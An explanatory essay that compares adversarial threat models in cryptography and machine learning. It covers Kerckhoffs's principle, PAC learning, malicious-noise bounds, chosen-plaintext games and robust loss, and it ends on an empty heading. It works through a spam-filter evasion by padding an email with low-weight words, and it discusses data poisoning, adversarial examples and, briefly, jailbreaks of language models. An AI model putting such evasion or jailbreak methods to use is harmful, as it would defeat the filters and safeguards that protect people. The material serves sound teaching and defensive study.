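# Adversarial threat models in machine learning and in cryptography

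## What is a threat model, and how do the two fields start from different ones?

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute safely while an opponent tries to interfere. Machine learning is the study of programs that learn a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Machine learning now faces opponents too, because companies use trained models to filter mail, assess loans and answer questions from strangers, and some of the people who supply the inputs would gain from fooling the models.

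Security researchers call the opponent they assume in an analysis the *adversary*. A *threat model* is a statement of what needs protection, from which adversary, and what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers write one before designing anything, but the textbook formulation of machine learning doesn't include one. Much of the difficulty of securing AI systems follows from that omission.

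### Learning from examples

Spam filtering is a standard classroom example, used in lecture slides from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, to introduce the subject. A designer has old emails, each labelled spam or not spam, and wants a rule that will label new emails correctly. Learning a rule from labelled examples is called supervised learning.

Koplow and Vedula (2026), in *Lecture 3*, a set of notes from an MIT course on the overlap of the two fields, write $x$ for an input (here an email), $y$ for its correct label, and $h$ for the rule, or model, that predicts a label from an input. They write $D$ for a probability distribution over labelled inputs. One can picture $D$ as an endless drum of mail from which every email, old or new, comes out at random. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The designer wants to make the expected loss small:

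$$L_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell(h(x),\, y)\right]$$

The expected loss is the model's average loss over emails drawn at random from the distribution. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the expected loss is the probability that the model mislabels a random email.

Nobody can compute this expected loss, because nobody knows $D$. The designer can compute the average loss on the training emails, and usually picks the $h$ that makes this average small, trusting that the training emails resemble those drawn from $D$. This trust rests on the *i.i.d. assumption* (independent and identically distributed) that the training emails and all later emails are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, if the family of rules is not too rich, a large enough training set will provably yield, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes,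 a rule whose expected loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many examples.

As Koplow and Vedula point out, the number of examples needed does not depend on $D$, so the guarantee holds for every distribution. It does not protect against an opponent, because the training mail and the later mail must both come from the same $D$, which cannot change in response to $h$. The formula does not account for a person who studies the model and then chooses $x$.

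### Keys and ciphers

The oldest problem in cryptography includes an opponent from the start. Alice wants to send Bob a message over a channel that Eve is listening to. An encryption scheme gives Alice and Bob three procedures: one generates a secret key, one uses the key to turn the message into a ciphertext, and one uses the key to turn the ciphertext back into the message.

*Lecture 4* of the same course (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026) works through a small example. The key is 10111 and the message is 00011. Alice compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and sends 10100. Bob compares 10100 with the key in the same way and recovers 00011. Eve sees 10100 but learns nothing about the message, because each of the 32 possible messages would produce that ciphertext under exactly one of the 32 possible keys. The drawback of this scheme, called the one-time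 pad, is that the key must be as long as the message and can be used only once.

The one-time pad stays secure even if Eve knows how it works. Cryptographers demand this of every scheme. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the requirement in 1883, and it is now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*. It says that a system should stay secure when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. Bitansky (2026) gives the practical reason in *Lecture 1* of a New York University course. An enemy can steal a method fairly easily, and a secret method is useless once stolen. If the enemy steals a key, Alice and Bob can draw another at random and keep using the same method. The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a text by the same amount, fails the test because anyone who knows the method has only 26 shifts to try. Designers may still keep their methods private, as the textbook *Joy of Cryptography*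 notes, but they may not rely on that secrecy for security.

Given enough time, an adversary can break any cipher whose key is much shorter than its messages by trying every key. A 256-bit key, a length Bitansky calls reasonable, has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than $10^{51}$ years. Modern cryptography therefore limits the adversary, Eve, to efficient computation. Formally, she may run any procedure, including a randomized one, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The threat model places no other restriction on her strategy, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

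### The cryptographic recipe

In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of the MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) present cryptography's working method as a recipe. The first step is to define the task. For encryption, Bob must be able to read what Alice sent. The next step is to model the adversary. Eve sees the ciphertexts and knows the encryption method, but she lacks the key and is limited to efficient computation.

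The third step is to define security, meaning to fix exactly what Eve must be unable to do, and it is easy to get wrong. Bitansky tries out the definition that Eve must not be able to recover the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message in the clear passes, because Eve then learns nothing whatever about the key. (Later definitions take the form of a contest between the adversary and the system.)

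Cryptographers build something only after this, and then prove that the construction meets the definition under a stated assumption. The assumption is most often that some mathematical problem is too hard for any efficient algorithm, though Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan also list assumptions about trustworthy hardware and about how many of the participants conspire. The proof shows that anyone who broke the scheme would also have refuted the assumption. Sometimes cryptographers instead prove that no construction can meet the definition. They then have to settle for a weaker definition or a weaker adversary, or look for a new assumption.

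Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose applying the same method to machine learning, with "trustworthy" in place of "secure", and they acknowledge the obstacles. In a separate talk, *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan describes cryptography as "theory first, adversarial, maximalistic" and machine learning as "empirical, optimistic, pragmatic". He expects that combining them will require new tools and new hard problems.

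### The parts of a threat model

Another cryptography course at MIT starts from a locked safe: nobody with only a screwdriver should be able to get the jewels out within eight hours. Most of a threat model is already in that sentence. There is a goal (the jewels), a kind of access (the outside of the safe, with a screwdriver) and a budget of resources (eight hours). What is missing is the burglar's knowledge, and under Kerckhoffs's principle the safe's designer should assume that the burglar owns the blueprints. Filling in the four items for Eve and for someone who sends spam gives this:

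| | Eve, facing a cipher | A sender, facing a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn anything about the message beyond its length | Get an advertisement into the inbox |
| Knowledge | The method, without the key | Anywhere from nothing to the filter's full internals |
| Access | Ciphertexts on the channel | Can send emails and see where they land |
| Resources | Any efficient computation | A few accounts, a little money, an ordinary computer |

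Machine learning has its own terms for what the adversary knows. *White-box access* means the adversary sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its other internals. *Black-box access* means the adversary can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call everything in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's structure but not its weights. They consider white-box access a very strong assumption and black-box attacks the most practical. Their main reason for analysing white-box attacks anyway is to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

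That reasoning is close to Kerckhoffs's, and Goldwasser adds "Good for ML too" to his principle in her slides for MIT's *Lecture 4* (2026). But the principle fits machine learning only loosely. A cipher's key can remain secret after Eve learns the method, but an ordinary spam filter has nothing that corresponds to a key, so an adversary with white-box access knows everything about it. The weights could be treated as the key, but they make a poor one because they are produced by training on data, and the mail provider can't replace leaked weights by simply drawing a new set at random.

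### One filter, two questions

Suppose an email filter correctly labels 99% of a test set of 10,000 emails from last month, none of which were used in training. If next month's mail comes from the same distribution, the designer can be fairly confident that the filter's true accuracy is between 98.8% and 99.2%.

Now suppose a sender wants to get one particular advertisement past the filter. The sender opens an account with the same mail provider, sends the advertisement to it, and checks whether it landed in the inbox or the spam folder. If it landed in the spam folder, the sender changes some words and tries again. If each rewording independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The sender then mails the successful version to a million people. The designer's measurement of 99% was correct when it was made,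 but the sender has since changed the mail in response to the filter.

Many simple spam filters give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in an email, and mark it as spam if the total is above zero. A sender with white-box access can read the weights, which is faster than rewording blindly. Suppose "free" counts +2 and "pills" +3, while "agenda", "invoice", "meeting" and "regards" count −1.5 each. An advertisement with the first two words scores 5. Adding the other four at the bottom lowers the score to −1, and the email gets through without any trial messages. The altered email is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has changed so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often imperceptible, as it may be in a photograph, but here the added words can be visible as long as the email still works as an advertisement.

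The designer and the sender are asking different questions about the same filter. The designer asks about the *average case*, how the filter does on ordinary mail. The sender's interest is in the *worst case*, the outcome under the most damaging strategy open to an adversary. It takes only a small change to write this into the formula. Let $R(x)$ be the set of emails that a sender would be equally happy to send in place of $x$; for honest mail it contains $x$ alone. The loss that matters against a sender who always finds the best rewording is

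$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in R(x)} \ell(h(x'),\, y)\right]$$

Average-case and worst-case failure rates can differ almost as much as two probabilities can. If every spam email has 1,000 acceptable wordings and the filter catches 999 of them, a wording picked at random gets through once in a thousand times, while the best wording gets through every time. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) makes the general point that a model's accuracy implies good average-case performance but implies nothing about the worst case. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (Pira and Rebentrost, 2026) places classical supervised learning at the average-case, i.i.d. end of a spectrum and adversarial machine learning near the other end. It lists early spam filtering among the applications that first revealed strategic evasion.

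Cryptographers use averages too. Their guarantees are probabilities, and Moraitaki and Pulling stress that the underlying problems must be hard on randomly chosen instances, since a problem with only a few hard instances is no use for picking keys. But Alice draws the key at random, without any influence from Eve, and the guarantee then covers any pair of messages, even a pair that Eve has picked. In the expected loss, the randomness is in the emails, and the sender writes some of those. A sender who can add emails to the training set, with labels of their choice, also influences the training data, which the i.i.d. assumption covers as well. This is called *data poisoning*, and Vassilev and colleagues trace it in spam classification back to 2008.

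The limit on computing power also does little to protect the filter. It protects Alice's encrypted message because Eve would need an astronomical number of steps to read it without the key, but the sender in the example needed only to send a few hundred emails or do some addition.

Even the worst-case formula leaves open what belongs in $R(x)$. A computer can check whether Eve has guessed a message correctly. But a human reader has to judge whether a reworded advertisement is still the same advertisement, and nobody has defined that judgement precisely enough to prove a theorem about it.

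## Why was machine learning built without an adversary in mind?

In *On Trust*, a talk to OpenAI's community forum, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2024) argues that adversaries are part of the definition of a cryptographic problem. If nobody were listening to the channel, Alice could send her messages unencrypted and there would be no problem to solve. Machine learning, she says, "is not designed for adversarial context". A program that recognises speech, by contrast, is hard to build even if every speaker is trying to help.

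This is accurate about the textbook definitions, but the history is more complicated. Cryptographers always assumed an enemy, but took about a century to define exactly what that enemy must fail to do. Learning theorists began proving theorems about adversaries within a few years of their field's founding definition, but most people who built learning systems did not use that work.

### From Kerckhoffs to a definition

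In 1883, when armies wanted a secure telegraph, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists. The first is that the system be "substantially, if not mathematically, undecipherable", and the second is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Others include portable equipment that one person can operate and keys that people can remember without notes. The list doesn't explain how a designer could check that a system meets the first requirement.

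An exact definition took another 66 years. Claude Shannon wrote a confidential report on ciphers in 1946 and published its contents in 1949 as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. The paper assumes that the enemy knows the system, and calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". It compares this to game theory, where one assumes that the opponent has found out one's strategy. It then defines *perfect secrecy* to mean that intercepting the ciphertext doesn't change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message. If the enemy thought beforehand that the message was "retreat" with probability 30%, the probability must still be 30% afterwards. The one-time pad meets this definition. Shannon proved that any system that meets it needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which rules out short keys for long messages.

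Shannon had no comparable definition for ciphers with short keys. He estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to determine the solution of a simple substitution cipher, so beyond that length the cipher protects a message only through the work needed to find the solution. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) supplied a definition, requiring that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext obtain no information about the message. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), limits the adversary to efficient computation and proves the result for messages with any probability distribution.

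Machine learning's founding definition deliberately left out the inputs an attacker would use. This is more telling than the field's lack of a finished definition of security. It would be unfair to fault machine learning for that lack alone, because cryptography also developed slowly. Ninety-nine years separate Kerckhoffs's list from the 1982 paper, and Goldwasser says in her talk that cryptography's recipe is very simple but "took years to come up with".

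### Valiant's natural inputs

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave machine learning its first widely used account of what an efficient learner must achieve. In this model, a learner receives examples of a concept, such as "elephant", at the frequencies with which they occur in nature. The learner may also be able to ask an "oracle", perhaps a human expert, whether a given case fits the concept. A class of concepts is learnable if some efficient algorithm will, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of cases that occur at those same frequencies. Later writers call this *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

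Valiant explains the idea with an urn. Suppose it holds a huge number of marbles of $S$ types, and a learner wants a sample that includes every type except for some that together make up less than a fraction $1/h$ of the urn. He proves that the learner can achieve this, with a probability of at least $1-1/h$, by drawing

$$2h(S+\ln h)$$

marbles. For ten types and $h=100$ the formula gives 2,921 draws, and it makes no difference how common each type is. If one type accounts for a single marble in 10,000, there is a 75% chance that the sample does not include it. That does no harm, because the urn will hardly ever produce that type later either. But someone who could choose the next marble would choose exactly that one.

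Valiant writes that teacher and learner need to agree only on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, and that their "behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant". He suggests that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. He wanted a theory that would help explain human learning and help engineers build machines that learn, and natural inputs are what matter for both purposes.

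Valiant also had a mathematical reason for allowing errors on rare inputs. He points out that an arbitrary collection of examples can't reliably determine even a very simple rule, such as a list of conditions that must all hold. A learner that had to be right about every conceivable email after seeing a few thousand would usually fail, even without an attacker. With errors on rare inputs allowed, Valiant could prove that whole classes of rules are learnable.

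### The learner as eavesdropper

Valiant knew about adversaries when he left them out of his model of learning. In the same 1984 paper, he uses cryptography to argue that some functions are impossible to learn. If a cipher withstands an enemy who can choose messages and see their encryptions, then no efficient algorithm can learn the encryption function from examples, because such an algorithm would be a successful attack.

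Kearns and Valiant developed this into a series of theorems in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989. They start from public-key encryption, in which Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her but keeps to herself the secret needed to decrypt them. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme of this kind, Alice tells everyone to cube a number and send her the remainder after division by 33. To send the number 4, Bob cubes it to get 64 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, takes the remainder again, and gets 4.

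Eve doesn't know that seven is the right power, but she can encrypt numbers of her own. Each one gives her a solved example of decryption: 8 decrypts to 2, 27 to 3 and 26 to 5. If a learning algorithm could work out the decryption rule from such examples, Eve could use it to read Bob's mail. (With a number as small as 33 she could simply try everything. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

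Alice's decryption rule is hard to learn even though it is short. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient algorithm for learning any of several simple families of rules would break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. One of these families consists of threshold circuits of fixed depth, which they describe as simplified neural networks. The theorem concerns the hardest rules in each family, so it doesn't rule out a network learning to recognise spam.

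Rivest (1991), one of the inventors of RSA, calls machine learning and codebreaking "sister fields" in his survey *Cryptography and Machine Learning*. The codebreaker's unknown key corresponds to the learner's unknown rule, and the messages the codebreaker can obtain correspond to training examples. He writes that cryptography has influenced learning theory mainly through proofs that certain things cannot be learned. Goldwasser (2020) similarly remarks in *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI* that a success in one field often gave the other an example of an impossible task.

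In all of this work, the learning algorithm is the attacker, and cryptographers want it to fail. Researchers in the two fields could therefore exchange theorems for years without asking what happens when someone attacks the learner.

### Malicious errors

Some theorists did consider an adversary. Valiant added corrupted examples to his model in 1985, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, worked out how much corruption a learner can tolerate. Each time their learner requests an example, there is a fixed probability $\beta$ that an adversary can replace it. This adversary is stronger than cryptography's Eve in that it has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state.

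If the learner is to keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$, Kearns and Li proved, the corruption rate must satisfy

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the limit is one example in eleven, or about 9%. More data or computing time cannot raise it.

The proof constructs two worlds that look the same to the learner. Suppose a filter receives separate streams of spam and honest mail. In world A, invoices make up 10% of the spam and newsletters are honest. The adversary replaces one spam example in eleven with a newsletter. Invoices are a tenth of the remaining ten-elevenths, so the learner sees one-eleventh invoices and one-eleventh newsletters in the spam stream. In world B, newsletters make up 10% of the spam, invoices are honest, and the adversary inserts invoices, so the learner again sees one-eleventh of each. The adversary corrupts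 the honest mail in the same way, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two worlds, and any rule the learner produces will have an error rate of at least 10% in one of them.

Random mistakes are much easier to handle. Kearns and Li note that if the examples are genuine and the only errors are random mistakes in their labels, efficient algorithms for some classes of rules can tolerate any error rate below one half.

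These results count against a strong reading of Goldwasser's claim, though less than the word "malicious" suggests. Kearns and Li motivate the model with an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable transmission equipment. They assume an adversary to avoid assuming anything about the form faults take. They also test the finished rule on clean examples from the original distribution, so their adversary, unlike a spammer, can't alter the inputs that arrive after training.

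Theorists are still extending this line of work. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts randomly selected examples with one who chooses which examples to corrupt. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an adversary who knows which case the learner will be tested on, such as a business that plants fake "likes" to get its content in front of certain users. They place this attack outside classical PAC learning because the training data now depends on the test case. They show that when no rule in the learner's family is perfect, corrupting a fraction $\eta$ of the examples can add an error of roughly $\sqrt{d\eta}$, where $d$ measures how rich the family is. Under this formula, cutting the corruption to a quarter only halves the added error.

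Online learning goes further and drops the fixed distribution. The learner predicts one case at a time, finding out the right answer after each, and an adversary may choose every case after studying the learner. Nick Littlestone's 1988 work is an early example. The simplest result in the area starts with a set of rules, say 1,000, one of which is always right. The learner follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most nine mistakes, whatever the adversary does.

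But the guarantee holds only if some rule in the family is perfect and someone reveals the right answer each time. When no rule is perfect, theorists compare the learner with the best rule in the family. If spammers can beat every rule in the family, a learner may match the best rule and still let most of the spam through.

### Test sets and scraped data

Most people who built learning systems took their habits from statistics rather than from these theorems. A statistician who samples households to estimate average income can assume that the households won't change their incomes in response. Statisticians did study bad data. In 1964, for example, Peter Huber studied how to estimate an average when some unknown process has contaminated a fraction of the measurements. He was concerned with gross errors, of which sabotage was at most a special case.

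The standard way to compare learning systems relies on the same assumption. Researchers shuffle a set of examples, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, the *held-out test set*. This random split guards against rewarding a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it also makes the test examples resemble the training examples, as the i.i.d. assumption requires.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which did much to turn the field towards neural networks, programs had five guesses at the content of each of 100,000 held-out photographs. The winning network, AlexNet, missed 15.3% of them, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The score was an average over photographs that nobody had tampered with, so contestants gained nothing by making a network harder to fool.

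The data also came from strangers. ImageNet's organisers gathered photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers built the training text for GPT-2, an early large language model, from about eight million web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three. The score threshold was a reasonable way to avoid dull pages, but a person with a few spare accounts could get past it. Larger collections lowered the average error and gave more people a chance to tamper with the data, but test scores showed only the lower error. As late as 2017, *Learning from Untrusted Data*, by Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant, observed that the vast majority of theoretical results in machine learning and statistics assume reliable training data.

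### Spam filters and image classifiers

Practical work on adversaries began in applications that already had them, such as spam filtering. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues objected that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the process producing the data does not depend on what the data miner does. They treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to an email carries a penalty for the sender, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the email through. The designer works out that strategy and adjusts the filter to anticipate it. In their experiments, the adjusted filter did far better against such a sender than the unadjusted one did.

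In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail and found that adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked messages past either of two common types of filter. If a spammer could first send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. They also proved that, for filters that add up word weights, a spammer needs only a modest number of test messages to find a change to the message that is close to the smallest that works.

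"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (Marco Barreno and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks by whether the attacker interferes with training or only with later inputs. Alani (2019), in *Applications of Machine Learning in Cryptography*, notes that Barreno and colleagues also modelled the attacker's work function, the effort an attack takes, which codebreakers have long considered.

Two 2013 papers extended this to neural networks. Battista Biggio and colleagues, who came from security research and had an attacker in mind, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by calculating which small changes to a file would lower its suspicion score fastest. Christian Szegedy and colleagues were studying how neural networks represent images, without considering an attacker. They found that for every image they tried, including photographs given to AlexNet, they could compute an adversarial example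 that looked almost the same. These images often fooled other networks trained on different data.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie close to practically every ordinary image but are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one. If so, they are like the rare marble in Valiant's urn.

### Goals, attackers and money

The best explanation for the original definition is that machine learning and cryptography had different goals. Valiant knew of the alternative, since he gave his reason for ignoring unnatural inputs in a paper that draws on the cryptographers' adversary. A year later he was studying malicious errors.

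A lack of attackers better explains what came next. Kearns and Li had to illustrate their adversary with faulty equipment because hardly anyone in 1988 gained from fooling a learning program. Spammers changed that, and the first substantial applied work on adversaries followed within a few years of learned spam filters coming into wide use. Image recognition researchers faced no equivalent of the spammer and kept ranking their systems by average accuracy. This explanation is incomplete, since Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples without any attacker to prompt them.

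Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation. It can't account for a definition from 1984, when there was little to sell, and academics ran the ImageNet contest. Meek worked at Microsoft, which had mail users to protect, and several of Szegedy's co-authors worked at Google, so companies paid for some of the research that exposed the problem. Commercial pressure may have mattered more after 2013, when firms knew about the weakness and deployed models anyway, but that is too late to explain why the field began without an adversary. Goldwasser notes that methods with proofs behind them are often too slow to use at the scale of a large model, which would give firms a reason to leave the problem unsolved.

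If machine learning left out the adversary mainly because of its goals, adding one takes more than correcting an oversight. Valiant could prove that learning is possible because he did not ask about unnatural inputs. Anyone who includes them has to restrict the problem in some other way, just as Goldwasser and Micali limited the adversary's computing time.

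## What does "secure" mean for a cipher, and can it mean the same for a model?

To prove that a cipher gives Eve "no information" about the message, as Goldwasser and Micali required, cryptographers have to turn that phrase into a quantity they can calculate. They do this with a *security game*, a defined contest between an adversary and a system, in which the adversary's chance of winning measures how secure the system is. Machine learning researchers have defined a similar game for models, but proofs are much harder to obtain there.

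### Two messages and a hidden coin

Eve can sometimes influence what Alice encrypts. During the Second World War, as Heninger (2026) recounts in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a course at UC San Diego, British forces laid mines in particular places in the hope that the Germans would send encrypted messages about them. A malicious web page can do something similar today by making a visitor's browser send encrypted requests. The standard game for encryption therefore lets Eve have any message she likes encrypted under Alice's key. Cryptographers call an unencrypted message a plaintext, and this is the *chosen-plaintext game*. It runs as follows, in a version close to the one in the lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives*:

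1. A referee draws a secret key at random.
2. Eve sends the referee as many messages as she has time for and gets back the encryption of each.
3. Eve picks two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
4. The referee flips a hidden coin $b$, which comes up 0 or 1, and gives Eve the encryption of $m_b$.
5. Eve may ask for more encryptions, including those of $m_0$ and $m_1$. She then guesses $b$.

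Eve can win half the time by tossing a coin of her own, so what counts is her *advantage*, the amount by which she beats that:

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{Eve guesses } b] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A cipher is secure in this sense if every efficient adversary has a *negligible* advantage, meaning that for every fixed power $c$, the advantage falls below $1/n^c$ and stays there once the key length $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible (it is below $1/n^{10}$ for every $n$ from 59 upwards), but $1/n^3$ is not. This definition fits the limit on Eve's computing time, because if her time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, neither does the number of times she can repeat an attack, and a negligible chance multiplied by that number is still negligible.

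Letting Eve choose both messages makes the definition cover every kind of leak. Suppose some program can guess the last bit of a message from its ciphertext 60% of the time. Eve submits one message that ends in 0 and another that ends in 1, runs the program on the ciphertext, and wins 60% of her games. Oregon State University's *Security against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, a chapter of *The Joy of Cryptography*, gives this argument and extends it to any other partial information, such as the language of the message or whether it is in capitals.

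### Why a repeated ciphertext loses

In an example from course notes at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, Eve knows that Alice will send either "Yes" or "No". If the cipher always encrypts a message the same way, Eve can ask for the encryption of "Yes" and compare it with what Alice sends. In the game, she asks for the encryption of $m_0$, guesses 0 if it equals the ciphertext from the referee, and guesses 1 otherwise. She is right every time, so her advantage is one half, the largest possible. The attack doesn't use the cipher's inner workings, so making the cipher more complicated doesn't help if it still encrypts a message the same way each time.

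The one-time pad also fails if Alice reuses a key. If her key is 10111, as in the earlier example, Eve can ask for the encryption of 00000 and receive 10111, the key itself. This is why Alice may use each key only once.

The weakness matters in practice because an obvious way to encrypt a long message is to cut it into blocks and encrypt each one separately with the same key. Identical blocks then produce identical ciphertexts, so the outline of an encrypted picture can remain visible. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Zoom was encrypting video calls this way.

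### Proof by reduction

The remedy is to make encryption random. In a construction that Heninger presents, Alice draws a fresh random string $r$ for each message $m$ and sends

$$\big(r,\; F_k(r)\oplus m\big)$$

where $\oplus$ is the digit-by-digit comparison from the one-time pad and $F$ is a *pseudorandom function*. This is a function with a secret key $k$ whose outputs no efficient program can tell from the outputs of a function filled in by coin flips. Bob knows $k$, so he can compute $F_k(r)$ and remove it. Eve sees $r$ but can't do the same, and when Alice repeats a message, the new $r$ gives a new ciphertext.

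A *reduction* proves that this works by showing that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the problem assumed to be hard, which here is telling $F$ from a truly random function. Suppose a program wins the chosen-plaintext game with probability $\tfrac12+d$. A tester has a sealed box that contains either $F_k$ or a random function and must determine which. The tester referees the game, uses the box wherever the scheme calls for $F$, and answers "it is $F$" whenever the program wins.

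If the box contains $F_k$, the program is playing the real game and wins with probability $\tfrac12+d$. If it contains a random function, then $m_b$ is hidden under what amounts to a one-time pad. The program can beat a coin toss only if the $r$ in its challenge also turns up in one of its $Q$ other requests. For an $r$ of $n$ bits, the chance of that is at most $Q/2^n$. So the tester says "it is $F$" more often in the first case than in the second, by at least

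$$d-\frac{Q}{2^n}$$

If no efficient tester can tell the two boxes apart by more than a negligible margin, $d$ can exceed $Q/2^n$ by at most that margin. With $n=128$ and a trillion requests, $Q/2^n$ is about $3\times10^{-27}$. The scheme would be insecure with a short $r$. WEP, the original encryption standard for Wi-Fi, used a 24-bit value for $r$, and Heninger notes that the values repeat with 50% probability after 5,000 packets. Two packets with the same value have the same mask, so anyone who compares them learns where their contents differ.

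The proof still depends on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a certain mathematical problem. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan trace this dependence back to one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo. The cubing step in the toy RSA example is a candidate if a product of two large primes replaces 33. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, and use that to build an encryption scheme. Theorists lack the tools to prove such problems hard, but they can study an assumption separately from any product that relies on it (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022, *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*).

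### Robustness written as a game

The usual definition of a robust image classifier comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They start from the expected loss and let an adversary add a small change $\delta$ to each image before the model sees it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

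This is the earlier formula for the spam sender, with the vague set $R(x)$ replaced by a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image. The designer chooses how to measure distance. A common choice limits how much each pixel can change, often to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Another is ordinary straight-line distance, treating the image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. Training then means finding the model $h$ that minimizes this *robust loss*.

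| | Chosen-plaintext game | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | The key, the coin and the encryption | The image and its label |
| Adversary's choice | Both messages, plus any number of test messages | A change $\delta$ to the image |
| Limit on the adversary | Efficient computation | $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ |
| Adversary wins if | The guess equals the coin | The model's answer differs from $y$ |
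| Chance of winning without trying | One half | The model's ordinary error rate |
| Designer's aim | Negligible advantage | The lowest loss that training can reach |

In one respect, the definition for models is stricter than the one for ciphers. The maximum runs over every change in the ball, however long it would take to find, so a model with a robust loss of zero would withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power, which a cipher with a short key can't do. But the model's adversary has to stay close to an image that came from $D$, while Eve may send any message.

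Mądry and colleagues couldn't calculate the maximum exactly, so they too restricted the adversary's methods, a restriction they compared to cryptography's limit on computing time. Their "first-order" adversary uses only gradients, which show how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Their attack nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. From 100,000 random starting points, it reached about the same loss each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and they trained their networks on the images it produced. This is good evidence about one family of attacks, whereas cryptography's limit on computing time lets Eve use any method that finishes within it.

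### Correct answers and key length

As with reworded advertisements, nobody has an exact rule for which altered images still have the same correct label. The robust loss assigns the original image's label $y$ to every altered image in the ball, which is right only if no change that small can alter what the picture shows.

A handwritten 7 might have a top bar five black pixels long, on a scale where black is 1 and white is 0. Erasing the bar turns the 7 into a 1 and moves the image a distance of $\sqrt5$, about 2.2. If $\varepsilon$ is 2.5, the formula penalises a model for correctly calling the result a 1. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies such cases, in which the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't, and finds that reducing ordinary adversarial examples can make these cases more common. A smaller ball avoids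 the problem but excludes more of the changes an adversary might make, such as tilting the page.

For language models, there is usually not even a ball to limit the attacker's input. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving harmful instructions. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the user typed, so researchers almost always allow any text. For image classifiers, they had to require that the picture stay nearly the same, because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog isn't an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that "harmful" also has no formal definition, and that researchers usually have a second language model judge whether an answer was harmful. People without expertise struggle to judge this too, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

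Cryptographers can also make a cipher more secure by lengthening the key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys Eve has to try and adds almost no work for Alice. A classifier's designer has no comparable parameter to adjust, and raising $\varepsilon$ only makes the designer's task harder. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resist attacks better, but they had no formula relating a network's size to the work an attacker must do.

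### Ciphers built from neural networks

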